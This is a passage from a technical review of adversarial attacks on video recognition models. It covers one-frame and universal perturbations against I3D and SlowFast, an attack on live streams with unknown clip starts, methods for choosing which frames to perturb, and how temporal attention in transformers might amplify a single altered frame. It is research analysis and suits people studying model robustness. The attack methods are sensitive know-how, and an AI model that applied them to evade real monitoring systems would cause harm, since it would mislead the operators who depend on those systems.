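A perturbation made for one vulnerable frame also tends to work at the others. This held for perturbations computed on single clips of I3D and SlowFast, and again for the universal ones. Adjacent frames are a different matter. In ir-CSN and I3D, perturbations transferred fairly well from a frame to its neighbours, but not in SlowFast, where the slow pathway never reads two adjacent frames. (In the shuffling paper, Hwang and colleagues describe transfer between nearby frames as low in I3D too.)

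Hwang and colleagues used the transfer between vulnerable frames by summing the gradients at all eight of them, but still added the finished perturbation only to the most vulnerable one. This worked better. With 200 training videos, the success rate was above 90% on both I3D and SlowFast at ε = 48 and 64, and with 500 or 1,000 videos it also passed 90% at ε = 32. Eight frames from each of 200 videos supply 1,600 gradients, about as many as one frame from each of 1,500 videos, which may be why so few videos were enough.

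These perturbations are much larger than those in the viewing test. Even the smallest uses twice the budget at which nearly everyone spotted the altered still. The paper reports no viewing test for them, so the evidence that people overlook a one-frame attack does not apply to the universal version.

### When the attacker does not know where the clip starts

A system that monitors live video takes clips from a continuous stream, and an attacker may not know which frame a clip will begin with. The attacker's frame 31 could be the model's frame 6. Hwang and colleagues use the cycle of four to get around this problem. They add the universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, whose numbers each leave a different remainder when divided by 4. These could be frames 1, 10, 19 and 24, which leave remainders 1, 2, 3 and 0, or frames 1 to 4. The pattern then repeats from frame 33.

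Since 32 is a multiple of 4, repeating the pattern preserves the remainders, so any 32 consecutive frames contain exactly one perturbed frame with each remainder. Wherever the clip starts, one of the four lands on a vulnerable position. With 1,000 training videos, the attack succeeded on more than 70% of videos for both I3D and SlowFast at all three budgets. The success rate is lower than when the start is known, probably in part because the perturbed frame can land on any of the eight vulnerable positions instead of the worst one. Unlike earlier attacks for live video, this one does not have to account for every possible offset while computing the perturbation.

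The method requires vulnerable frames that recur in a cycle, and Hwang and colleagues give no results for ir-CSN, which has no such cycle. It also assumes that the clip consists of consecutive frames. If the model took every second frame of the stream, its vulnerable frames would lie eight apart in the original video, and four perturbed frames could cover only half of the clip's possible starting points. The attacker would need to perturb eight frames in every 64, the same share as with consecutive frames, but would have to know how the model samples frames.

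The attack also changes an eighth of all frames, many more than one, and at budgets of 32 and up the changes would recur about once a second. But it reaches every clip of the video, which matters against a system that averages its outputs over clips, though Hwang and colleagues measured success only on single clips.

### Limits and later tests

All of these attacks except the random-noise search require the model's gradients. This is realistic when a system runs a public model whose weights an attacker can download, such as those in MMAction2, but less realistic for a private model. Hwang and colleagues tested transfer between frames of the same model, but not between models. Attacks may transfer poorly between models, since the vulnerable frames of I3D and SlowFast do not overlap and the best frame for attacking one is a poor choice for the other.

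Hwang and colleagues used only Kinetics-400, and success rates could differ on a dataset such as Something-Something v2, where recognition depends more on relating frames. Their attacks were also untargeted, so they do not show that an attacker can make the model predict a chosen label by perturbing one frame.

The largest gap is in testing attention models. Hwang and colleagues tested none in either paper, and later work on attacking selected frames has often tested older networks. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites the one-frame result and tests four models, including TSN, C3D and SlowFast, but no transformer. Recent attacks on attention models, such as the one in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), tend to perturb the whole clip.

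No published experiment appears to repeat the frame-by-frame test of *Just One Moment* on an attention model. A partial exception is *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024), which used the one-frame attack on a transformer called MViT to test a detector. It kept only the attacks that succeeded. This shows that one frame can change an attention model's label at least some of the time, but it gives neither a success rate nor a comparison of frame positions.

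The stride argument suggests what such a test might find. According to *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026), the transformers VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 group their 16 frames into 8 pairs at the input, while TimeSformer takes its 8 frames singly. The pairs do not overlap or skip any frames, so these models should have no equivalent of I3D's discarded windows. The learned weights for the two frames of a pair could still differ, as they do within I3D's kernel, and every second frame would then be more vulnerable than the one beside it. TimeSformer's input layer gives no reason to expect even this difference, so any vulnerable frames would have to arise later, in the attention layers.

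## Choosing which frames to perturb

An attacker who may alter four frames of a 32-frame clip has 35,960 sets of frames to choose from. Trying the attack on every set would take far too long, so most methods score frames by a measure of importance that is faster to compute and perturb the highest-scoring ones. An attacker with access to the model can base the scores on gradients or trial attacks, while one without access has to use up queries to score the frames.

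This is only worth doing if the chosen frames work better than random or evenly spaced ones, and on some models these simpler methods would do quite well. Four frames picked at random from 32 include at least one of the eight vulnerable frames of I3D or SlowFast about 70% of the time. In these models the vulnerable frames occur every four frames, so four frames spaced eight apart are either all vulnerable or all not. A fair comparison with even spacing would therefore have to try several starting frames.

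### Ranking frames by gradient

Heo, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Search-and-Attack*, first look for the most vulnerable frames and then perturb only those. Their simplest score is the magnitude of the gradient. For a small perturbation, the loss L rises by roughly the gradient times the perturbation. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most that a set I of frames can add to the loss is about

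ε · Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢL‖₁, with i running over the frames in I.

Here ∇ᵢL is the gradient with respect to the pixels of frame i, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its entries. Each frame contributes a separate term, so the best four frames are those with the largest sums. A single gradient computation gives all the sums.

This approximation holds only near the clean video, so a frame with a small gradient at the start may matter more after a few steps of the attack. The second score in *Search-and-Attack*, frame-wise robustness intensity, measures the effect directly. The attacker perturbs each frame on its own, records the loss, and adds up the losses for the frames in a set. This sum does not account for interactions between frames. If two neighbouring frames carry the same evidence, altering both may raise the loss little more than altering one. A greedy search can allow for this by choosing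 one frame at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice. Choosing four frames of 32 this way takes 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 122 evaluations, compared with 35,960 for testing every set of four.

The strongest version combined greedy search, the second score and projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM. Heo and colleagues tested their methods on I3D, SlowFast and another 3D convolutional network, R3D, and report results comparable to attacks that alter every frame. These results show that altering a few frames can be enough, but they do not show that the search was needed to find those frames. Hwang and colleagues altered only one frame, at the same position in every clip, and came close to the effect of altering all frames on I3D and SlowFast.

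### Searching for the best frame by trial

DeepSAVA, the attack by Mu and colleagues that nearly always fooled I3D by changing one frame of 40, chooses that frame by Bayesian optimisation. It runs a trial attack on one frame, records the loss, and uses the results so far to choose the next frame to try, which is the one most likely to improve on the best found. After a fixed number of trials, it keeps the best frame. The attack then adds noise to that frame and warps it slightly by taking each pixel's value from a nearby point.

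Mu and colleagues tested the effects of noise, warping and frame choice on I3D. Perturbing the first frame made it misclassify 10.1% of UCF101 videos with noise alone, 30.0% with warping alone, and 47.6% with both. Choosing which frame to perturb raised the last figure to 99.9%, so the choice of frame mattered more than the kind of change. On HMDB51, choosing the frame raised the success rate from 46.4% to 99.9%.

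Choosing the frame helped much less on the other two models. Success on UCF101 rose from 56.2% to 57.2% for the CNN with an LSTM, and from 68.9% to 70.4% for Inception-v3, an image network. The search tended to pick early frames for the LSTM, so the first frame was already close to the best choice. With four frames, success rose only from 93.0% to 93.5%, which is within the margin of error.

To check the search, Mu and colleagues also tried every frame in turn on 100 videos. This gave the same success rates on all three models but took 70 seconds per video instead of 16. The LSTM's rate was 55.8% either way, so this attack could not have fooled more of the videos by perturbing a different single frame. The check covers only single frames, where there are 40 candidates. Choosing four frames out of 40 gives 91,390 possible sets, so an efficient search would save more time but would also be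 more likely to miss the best set.

The first frame is a poor baseline for I3D because the model's first layer may give that frame little weight. The increase from 47.6% to 99.9% therefore shows that the frame's position matters, but not that the position must be searched for separately in each video. A random frame, or one good position used for every video, would have been a better baseline.

### Structural similarity and pixel budgets

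DeepSAVA's results are hard to compare with those of attacks that use a pixel budget, because it limits a different quantity. Mu and colleagues penalise a loss of structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of the original and altered frames:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of a window before and after the change, σ² and σ′² are the variances, c is the covariance between the two versions, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1.

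Suppose an attacker randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 8 grey levels. On a blank wall, where σ² is zero, the SSIM score drops to about 0.48 with the usual value of C₂ (58.5). In a textured area with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, it stays at about 0.98. Both changes are the same size under a pixel budget. Warping a frame so that a sharp edge moves by one pixel can change the pixels along the edge by 100 grey levels. That would exceed any budget in the one-frame experiments described earlier, but SSIM is fairly tolerant of small shifts and rotations.

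The choice of measure can even decide which attack looks stronger. Mu and colleagues ran the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su and their own on I3D under limits of both kinds, changing one frame of each UCF101 video:

| Limit | Earlier sparse attack, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2,1 norm of 0.08 | 40.5% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| l2,1 norm of 0.1 | 60.0% | 58.2% | 91.3% |
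| SSIM of 0.98 | 8.1% | 16.6% | 35.4% |
| SSIM of 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.5% |

When both attacks perturb the first frame, they succeed about equally often under the l2,1 limit of 0.1, but DeepSAVA succeeds five times as often as the other attack under the SSIM limit of 0.94. Each attack does relatively better under the measure it was designed to keep small. Choosing which frame to perturb helps under both limits.

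The meaning of the SSIM limits is not entirely clear. The paper's formula averages SSIM over the whole video, but altering one frame in 40 cannot bring that average below 0.95, so a limit of 0.94 would have no effect. Yet the older attack did far worse under this limit than under the l2,1 limits, so the limit must have had some effect. It probably applied to the altered frame alone.

### Ranking frames with queries

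An attacker without gradients can rank frames by removing them from an attack. The method of Wei, Chen and colleagues starts by replacing the clean video with one from another class, so the model gives a wrong label. It then restores one frame at a time to its clean version and checks how confident the model remains in the wrong label. If confidence stays high, replacing that frame contributed little to the attack. The method drops the least important frames from the attack first, and keeps a smaller set if the label is still wrong and the estimated perturbation stays within a bound. It starts refining the perturbation on the remaining frames only after this selection.

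Selecting frames saved few queries in untargeted attacks. Against C3D, the median number of queries fell from about 18,000 to 16,300 on UCF101 and from 14,500 to 13,500 on HMDB51. Against LRCN, it fell from 18,700 to 15,400 on HMDB51 but rose from 12,400 to 14,700 on UCF101. Targeted attacks needed more queries with selection, and the median for C3D on UCF101 rose from 208,000 to 313,000. Wei, Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to the search for frames, which used about 40% of the queries in targeted attacks and about 12% in untargeted ones.

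Even with frame selection, the untargeted attacks typically altered 12 or 13 of 16 frames. Restricting the perturbation to visually prominent regions of those frames reduced the median for C3D on UCF101 further, to 12,900. Wei, Chen and colleagues did not compare their ranking with a random one.

The ranking has a weakness because it measures the effect of swapping in whole frames from another video, whereas the final attack makes small changes. A highly ranked frame may therefore not matter to the attack.

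### Training an agent to choose

Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method picks its frames before the attack begins and never revises the choice. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent makes a choice (the action), receives a score for it (the reward), and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. Their agent receives its reward only after a complete attack, so each adjustment takes a lot of computation.

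AstFocus, a later attack described in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, updates its agents after every step. In each round, a temporal agent picks frames, and a spatial agent picks one 65-by-65-pixel patch in each. The temporal agent is an LSTM that reads features of each frame along with a summary of the whole video. It assigns each frame i a probability pᵢ and selects the frame with that probability. The attack then uses 60 queries to estimate the gradient on the selected patches and takes one step. If the label has not changed, both agents receive their rewards and update.

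The temporal agent's reward has three parts:

r = r₁ + 0.4 r₂ + 0.6 r₃

The first part, r₁, measures the attack's progress as the relative increase in V = exp(P(y′) − P(y)) during the round, where P(y) is the model's confidence in the true label and P(y′) is its confidence in the runner-up. The second part is exp(−|n − 10|/M), where n is the number of selected frames and M is the length of the clip, so it is highest when the agent selects exactly 10 frames. The third part is high when every frame in the video closely resembles one of the selected frames.

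Only r₁ depends on the model under attack. The other two reward a set of about 10 frames that summarises the video, and these frames may be almost evenly spaced when the video changes steadily. Ten frames is also a lot for an attack of this kind, and the final perturbation can cover more than 10 because the selection changes from round to round.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) uses a reinforcement learning agent to discard unimportant frames one at a time. The attack selects regions separately, using a measure of visual prominence rather than reinforcement learning.

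Two attacks from 2025 build on these designs. One, by Ramesh Babu and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs, keeps much the same temporal agent but has the spatial agent choose in two steps, first a large patch and then a smaller one inside it. It replaces the gradient estimate with a distortion of fixed strength (blur, noise or "dead pixels"), and once the attack succeeds, it undoes any changes that weren't needed.

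*RLVS* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added self-attention to the agent. An LSTM can lose information over a long sequence, whereas self-attention compares each frame directly with all the others. A final layer combines both sets of features into a probability for each frame. This attention is part of the attacker's selection network. The attacked models were LRCN and C3D, so the results don't measure the robustness of attention models.

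### Comparing success and queries

Ramesh Babu and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones on several models. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on UCF101 against TSM, an image network that passes some of its features between neighbouring frames. V-BAD, from 2019, perturbs every frame. "Sparse attack" is Yan and colleagues' method, with the key frames fixed in advance.

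| Attack | Frames perturbed | Success | Average queries | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | all | 84% | 2,803 | 6.0 |
| Sparse attack | fixed in advance | 58% | 8,529 | 3.4 |
| AstFocus | chosen each round | 96% | 1,138 | 3.4 |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, dead pixels | chosen each round | 94% | 306 | 2.5 |

The average query counts are hard to compare directly. By these averages, AstFocus appears to need well under half as many queries as V-BAD, and the newest attack about a quarter as many as AstFocus. The first three rows match the results that Wei, Wang and Yan published for AstFocus, which include failed attacks in the averages and cap each attack at 15,000 queries. V-BAD failed on 16 of the 100 test videos. If each failure used all 15,000 queries, failures account for 2,400 of V-BAD's average of 2,803, and its successful attacks averaged only about 480 queries.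 The same calculation gives about 560 for AstFocus and 3,800 for the Sparse attack.

These estimates depend heavily on when the failed attacks stopped. For V-BAD against another model, TSN, the calculation gives 60, which is implausibly low. Still, the estimates suggest that AstFocus had a lower average than V-BAD because it failed less often, rather than because its successful attacks were faster. Its clearer advantage is that it changed the video about half as much.

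The average of 306 queries must have been calculated differently. The limit in that experiment was 10,000 queries, so if 6% of the attacks had failed at the limit, they alone would have added 600 to the average. The attack may also need fewer queries for reasons unrelated to frame selection. AstFocus uses 60 queries per round to estimate a gradient, and the newer attack does not estimate one. The newer attack's agents also seem to have learned from a separate set of training videos, and the 306 probably excludes any queries used in that training.

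Dead pixels are also a different kind of change. If the term means pixels set to black, each may change by 100 grey levels or more, and the average change is low only because few pixels are affected. When the attack used blur instead, it succeeded on 85% of videos, with an average of 863 queries. With noise, it succeeded on 84%, with an average of 865 queries. Both success rates are lower than that of AstFocus.

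### Fixing the frames in advance

The Sparse attack changes the video about as much as AstFocus does but succeeds far less often. Wei, Wang and Yan attribute this to its fixed choice of frames. The attack also caps the change to each pixel, so once the pixels in the key frames approach the cap, it can change them little further and cannot switch to other frames. An attack that chooses frames again each round can also recover from a bad first choice. Inkawhich and colleagues' attack on optical flow models benefited similarly from recomputing its gradients after each step.

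The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because AstFocus also selects regions and Wei, Wang and Yan do not report a version that keeps its first selection of frames throughout. The Sparse attack also did much better in its original tests. Against C3D on UCF101, with a limit of 30,000 queries, Yan and colleagues reported 86% success for their full method and 83% for a variant that fixes the frames in advance. Its success was 42% in the AstFocus comparison, which allowed half as many queries. Fixing the frame did not harm DeepSAVA on I3D once the attack had found a good frame. DeepSAVA has exact gradients and tries out frames before settling on one, so fixing the frames may do harm mainly when the choice is poor or the gradients are noisy.

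The fixed-frame variant also casts doubt on the argument for feedback. Its agent gets no signal from the model under attack. It learns only from the videos and is rewarded for choosing a representative, varied set of frames of the right size. When Yan and colleagues compared it with their full method on two models and two datasets, the variant used fewer queries in all four cases and had a higher success rate in two. The full method, which is rewarded for small changes, made smaller ones in three. If the frames had to suit the model under attack, the variant should have done much worse.

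### Chosen frames against random ones

Few of these papers compare their selected frames with a random selection. In an ablation on 20 videos, Yan and colleagues compared their agent, which left three quarters of the frames clean, with an attack on every frame. The agent reduced the mean absolute perturbation across all frames from 6.5 to 1.9, but the mean over only the altered frames rose slightly, to about 7.3. The overall reduction therefore came from altering fewer frames, and a random quarter of the frames might have worked as well.

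Wei, Wang and Yan ran a random control for AstFocus, using C3D and 20 videos from HMDB51. They replaced both agents with random choices of frames and patches in every round. The table lists this control alongside their other tests with the same model and the same number of videos.

| Frames and patches | Success | Average queries | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
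| Agents rewarded only for the attack's progress | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |
| Random in each round | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Agents with all rewards | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

Random selection achieves half of the trained agents' gain in success over no selection, about 70% of their reduction in queries, and about 90% of their reduction in total change. Most of the benefit apparently comes from working on a small part of the video at a time, which makes the gradient easier to estimate from 60 queries. The trained agents raise success by a further 13 points and use 400 fewer queries than random selection.

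Feedback from the model does not seem to explain that remaining gain. Agents that learned only from the attack's progress had a lower success rate and used more queries than random selection. Adding the other rewards, which favour patches that contain objects and about 10 representative frames, improved their results. One reason may be that the agents have little time to learn from feedback. AstFocus starts with an untrained agent for each video, and 2,227 queries allow fewer than 40 rounds, while the paper's convergence plot levels off at around 400. However, the test used only 20 videos, so a 13-point difference amounts to fewer than three videos. The five repeats measure the randomness of the attack, not how much results would vary with other videos. The control also randomised frames and patches together, so it cannot show how much the choice of frames contributed.

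Song and colleagues also ran a random control, on 20 UCF101 videos with LRCN. Their agent beat random frames on every measure, and also beat a version without self-attention. But they show the best result for each measure from the repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In their larger result, selecting frames cut the average number of queries by 37.9% and the mean absolute perturbation by 7.7%, and raised success by 15.3%, compared with the same attack applied to all frames. Given the AstFocus control, random frames would probably achieve a good part of this improvement.

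The evidence that the choice of frame matters is strongest for I3D, where position makes a large difference whichever video the attacker uses. Query-based attacks clearly benefit from altering fewer frames, but only small tests support choosing those frames carefully. These results do not show that the selected frames contain the decisive moments of the action, or that the same frames would matter to another model. Mu and colleagues found that the best positions depended on the classifier.

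A smaller total change may not make an attack harder to detect. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* argues that concentrating a perturbation in a few frames makes it look unnatural to viewers and easier to find with detectors built for single images. The viewing test by Hwang and colleagues contradicts the claim about viewers but does not address the one about detectors.

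## How temporal attention spreads a change in one frame

I3D's first layer has the same weights for every video, so an attacker can pick a frame with a large weight but can't change that weight. With temporal attention, the weights depend on what the frames contain, so an attacker who alters a frame may also raise its weight. Researchers have published almost no one-frame experiments on models with temporal attention, but parts of the mechanism are simple enough to calculate, and experiments on images and precomputed video features test other parts.

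### The weight of one frame

Take a clip of 8 frames and one place in the image, such as the top left corner. For a patch at that place in a clean frame, temporal attention computes a weighted average over the same place in all 8 frames. A plain average would give the altered frame a weight of 1/8, and so does attention when all eight scores are equal. If the attack raises the altered frame's score by a and leaves the other seven alone, the softmax gives the altered frame a weight of

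eᵃ / (eᵃ + 7).

The table applies the same formula to longer clips.

| Rise in score (a) | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | 89% | 78% | 64% |

At a = 2, the altered frame in an 8-frame clip has more weight than the other seven together. Longer clips offer only limited extra protection. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, going from 8 frames to 32 raises the score needed for any given weight by only about 1.5.

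These figures apply when the scores start out equal. A frame whose score starts 2 below the others needs a rise of 2 just to reach a weight of 1/8. How far a change of a few grey levels can raise a score depends on the model's learned query and key matrices, and no one appears to have measured this for a video model.

### Changing the value and drawing attention

Altering a frame can affect the output in two ways, by changing the frame's value and by changing its weight. Let w be the frame's weight, v its value, and u the weighted average of the other seven values, so that the output is wv + (1 − w)u. If the attack changes w to w′ and v to v′, the output changes by

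w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)(v − u).

The average u stays the same, because a higher score for one frame shrinks the other seven weights by the same factor. (This applies to the queries of clean frames. The altered frame's own query also changes, which affects what it takes from the others.)

The second term is the effect of giving more weight to the frame's original content. If the frame looks like its neighbours, v is close to u and this term is close to zero. Drawing attention to such a frame has little effect on its own, but it multiplies the effect of a changed value. Raising the weight from 12.5% to 89% makes the same change in value count about seven times as much.

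The softmax limits how easily an attacker can shift the weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived an upper bound on how much one attention head can amplify a small change to its input:

‖W‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · m)

Here W is the value matrix, P is the table of attention weights, X contains the tokens, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The number m measures how strongly the weights respond to a change in the scores. The first term in the brackets covers changes in the values, and the second covers changes in the weights.

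When one token has all the weight, m is zero, and small changes in the scores have no effect. The maximum of m is 1/2, reached when two tokens each have half the weight. When N tokens have equal weights, m is 1/N, which is 1/8 for 8 frames and 1/196 for the 196 patches of one frame. By this measure alone, attention spread evenly over a few frames is easier to disturb than attention spread evenly over many patches, although the other factors also differ between the two.

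The first term behaves differently because ‖P‖ is 1 when every query spreads its weight evenly and reaches its maximum, √N, when all queries give their full weight to the same token. If every frame in a clip attends only to the same frame, small perturbations barely redirect the attention, but a change to that frame's value has its greatest effect.

Yudin and colleagues also tried to reduce m during training. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, this raised an image classifier's accuracy under a four-step attack at ε = 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. The gain suggests that the attention weights contribute to the classifier's vulnerability, though most of that vulnerability remained.

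Attention's sensitivity to a change in its input has no limit that holds for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this by setting one token to zero, so that its query gives every token equal weight. A slight change to that token shifts weight towards some of the other tokens, and the effect on its output grows with the variance of those tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports bounds for inputs of limited size, but these bounds grow with that size and with the number of tokens. TimeSformer rescales every token before it computes queries, keys and values, which limits the size of the inputs, but the resulting bound may still be far too loose to rule out an attack.

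Common attacks also make little use of the attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from self-attention. In *Give Me Your Attention*, they split the gradient of the attention layers into a part that passes through the values and a part that passes through the weights. In the first six layers, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. It was larger in later layers, reaching about a quarter of the part through the values in the last layer of ViT-B, a standard mid-sized model. Attacks such as I-FGSM follow the combined gradient, so they mostly change the values. If the same is true of temporal attention, their success rates may understate what an attacker could achieve.

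### From one patch to the whole clip

With divided attention, one altered patch affects every token in the clip within a single block. TimeSformer applies temporal attention before spatial attention, so the change first reaches the same position in all 8 frames and then spreads to all 1,568 tokens. Joint attention spreads the change to every token in a single step.

The change gets much weaker as it spreads. If all attention weights are equal and we ignore the learned matrices, the patch at the same place in a clean frame receives 1/8 of the change, and any other patch in that frame receives 1/196 of that, or 1/1,568. The altered patch keeps the whole change because a residual connection adds each step's output to its input token.

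An attacker who alters the whole frame largely avoids the second loss. The time step then passes an eighth of a change to each of the 196 places in every clean frame, and the space step averages these changes. If they all point the same way, the average is still an eighth of the original change. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, but a gradient-based attack will tend to choose changes that add up.

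TimeSformer bases its label on one extra token, the classification token, which collects information from the patches. In Bertasius and colleagues' formula, this token takes part in both the time step and the space step. The open-source library Towhee (2021), whose TimeSformer code builds on Facebook's original, leaves the token out of the time step. In the space step, the code makes one copy of the token per frame, lets each copy attend to the patches of its own frame, and averages the eight results.

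In this code, each frame supplies exactly an eighth of what the classification token receives in a block, whatever the frame contains, so an attacker cannot raise that share by increasing the frame's attention scores. With joint attention, the classification token attends to all 1,568 patches at once. If all patches started with equal scores and an attack raised the scores in one frame by 2, that frame would supply 51% of what the token receives from the patches.

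This gives some reason to expect divided attention to resist a one-frame attack better than joint attention, but the advantage may be small. Temporal attention puts some of the altered content into the other seven frames before the code takes its average, so the attacker can still draw attention in those frames. The classification token also carries altered content back to the patches of every frame, which attend to it in the next block.

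### Reach and strength

Convolution spreads a change more slowly than temporal attention does. With a kernel that covers 3 frames and a temporal stride of 1, each layer spreads the change by one frame in each direction. A change in the first frame needs 7 layers to reach the last frame of an 8-frame clip, and 31 layers in a 32-frame clip. Larger strides reduce the number of layers needed, because each time step after them represents several frames.

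A change that reaches more frames does not necessarily affect the label more. If every kernel weights its three frames equally, four convolutional layers leave 23% of the change at the altered frame and 1% at each frame four away. Attention with equal weights gives 12.5% to each of 8 frames. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so if the model then averages over the frames, the altered frame contributes an eighth either way, apart from effects at the ends of the clip.

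The difference comes from unequal weights. A convolution can also weight frames unequally, as I3D's first layer does, but its weights stay the same when the attacker alters a frame. With attention, the total weight that one frame receives from all 8 frames can range from almost 0 to almost 8, and the attacker has some influence over this total. Temporal attention is therefore risky mainly because the altered frame affects how strongly the frames are connected, and less because it connects them all.

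*Immune2V* (2026) describes a case where a change could reach later frames but faded quickly. The paper attacks a system that generates a video from one image. The system's encoder applies 3D convolutions to the image followed by blank frames. Noise in the image changed the first encoded segment, but the later segments quickly returned to their clean values. The blank frames make this input unusual, so the fading may be weaker or stronger in an ordinary clip.

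Some attention models are designed to limit how far a change in one frame spreads. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examines an image encoder that divides its input into separate groups of frames and finds that 0% of the attention crosses between groups. Altering a frame therefore cannot change the encoder's output for other groups. The limit applies only to the encoder, because the language model that receives its output can still combine information from different groups.

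The strength of this spread may also vary with layer depth. In *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer*, Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg (2026) disturbed clips and measured how far the average token moved at each layer of four families of video transformers. Spatial disturbances blurred, cropped or recoloured each frame, while temporal ones reversed the clip, shuffled blocks of frames or dropped some. Deeper layers responded relatively more to the temporal disturbances. The shift was gradual in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2.1, which were trained on video alone. In ViCLIP, which was trained on video and text, the relative response to temporal disturbances fell over the first few layers and recovered later.

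So a change can reach every token in the first block, but the layers that respond most to relations between frames may come later. The measurements are not enough to settle this. Ponbagavathi and colleagues used no adversarial perturbations, and because they rescaled both responses to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, their results do not show which kind of disturbance had the larger effect.

### One patch that captures an image model's attention

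The clearest evidence that an attacker can deliberately draw a model's attention comes from still images. Lovisotto and colleagues pasted a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which could take any value, into the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In a model that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch replaced exactly one of the 196 tokens, or 0.5% of the image.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, maximises the usual classification loss plus the average dot product between the patch's key and all the queries. They measure the dot products before the softmax, because a softmax that already gives one token nearly all the weight has almost no gradient. The attention term covers every layer and every attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). Another version includes only the query of the classification token.

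The table shows the accuracy that remained after 250 steps.

| Model | Clean | Usual loss | Attention term, all queries | Attention term, classification token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – | – |

The usual loss caused most of ViT-B's drop in accuracy, and the attention term removed only the last three points. The attention term had a greater effect on larger images, where the patch covered only 0.17% of the pixels. On DeiT-B, which is the same size as ViT-B but was trained differently, adding the term for all queries made the attack slightly less effective.

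ResNet-50 kept more than half of its accuracy, partly because of where the patch was. Moving the patch to the centre of the image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.1%, but left ViT-B's accuracy under the usual loss about the same, at 2.4%. This fits the fact that attention can carry a change from a corner to every part of the image in one layer, whereas convolutions need several layers to spread it that far.

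An experiment on DETR, an object detector that applies attention to the output of a convolutional network, gives better evidence on attention itself. One version of the attack was designed only to make the first attention layer concentrate on the patch, without regard to the detector's output. With a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, this version lowered the average precision of one large DETR model from 54.4 to 2.1, while the usual loss lowered it only to 31.8. On a smaller DETR model, average precision was 29.5 under the attention attack and 34.9 under the usual loss. Targeting attention was clearly effective, although the patch changed its token's value as well as its key.

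Lovisotto and colleagues used random tokens to study how much an attacker must change one token for its key to receive 99% of the attention weight from at least 95% of queries. The required change was smaller when the query and key matrices were larger, when the tokens had more dimensions, and when the average token was further from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a key towards the queries raises its score with all of them at once. Trained models seem to meet these conditions. In ViT-B's first layer, the combined query and key matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

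All of this concerns patches within an image and applies to frames only by analogy. Temporal attention uses the same softmax, but each token has fewer others to outweigh. If all scores start equal, a patch's score must rise by 5.3 for it to get half the weight among 196 patches, while a frame's score must rise by only 1.9 for it to get half the weight among 8 frames.

Other differences make capture harder in a one-frame attack. At ε = 8, the attacker can change all 50,176 pixels of the frame, but can only shift each one slightly, not replace it. Each of the 196 places also has its own temporal attention, so the attack has to draw attention in many places separately. The amount an attacker can change matters a great deal, since shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels raised ViT-B's accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 50.1%. Nobody seems to have checked whether queries and keys form separate clusters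 in temporal attention, and until someone does, the image results are little help in predicting how often a one-frame attack would succeed.

### Training the attention map to stay the same

If changes in the attention weights make a model vulnerable, training could try to prevent them. *Can't Fool Me* (Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu, 2021) takes this approach with a transformer that tags videos from YouTube-8M, a dataset of about 5 million videos. The dataset supplies features for each frame, already computed by an image network and an audio network. Each token stands for a whole frame, so all the attention is temporal. The model has one attention layer with 8 heads for the video features and another for the audio.

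The attack takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient G:

R = εG / ‖G‖₂

It adds R to the features, with ε = 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training adds the classification loss on attacked videos to the loss on clean ones. A-ART, the version that Choudhary and colleagues propose, also penalises any difference between the clean and the attacked attention map:

loss on clean videos + loss on attacked videos + 0.001 · ‖A − A′‖

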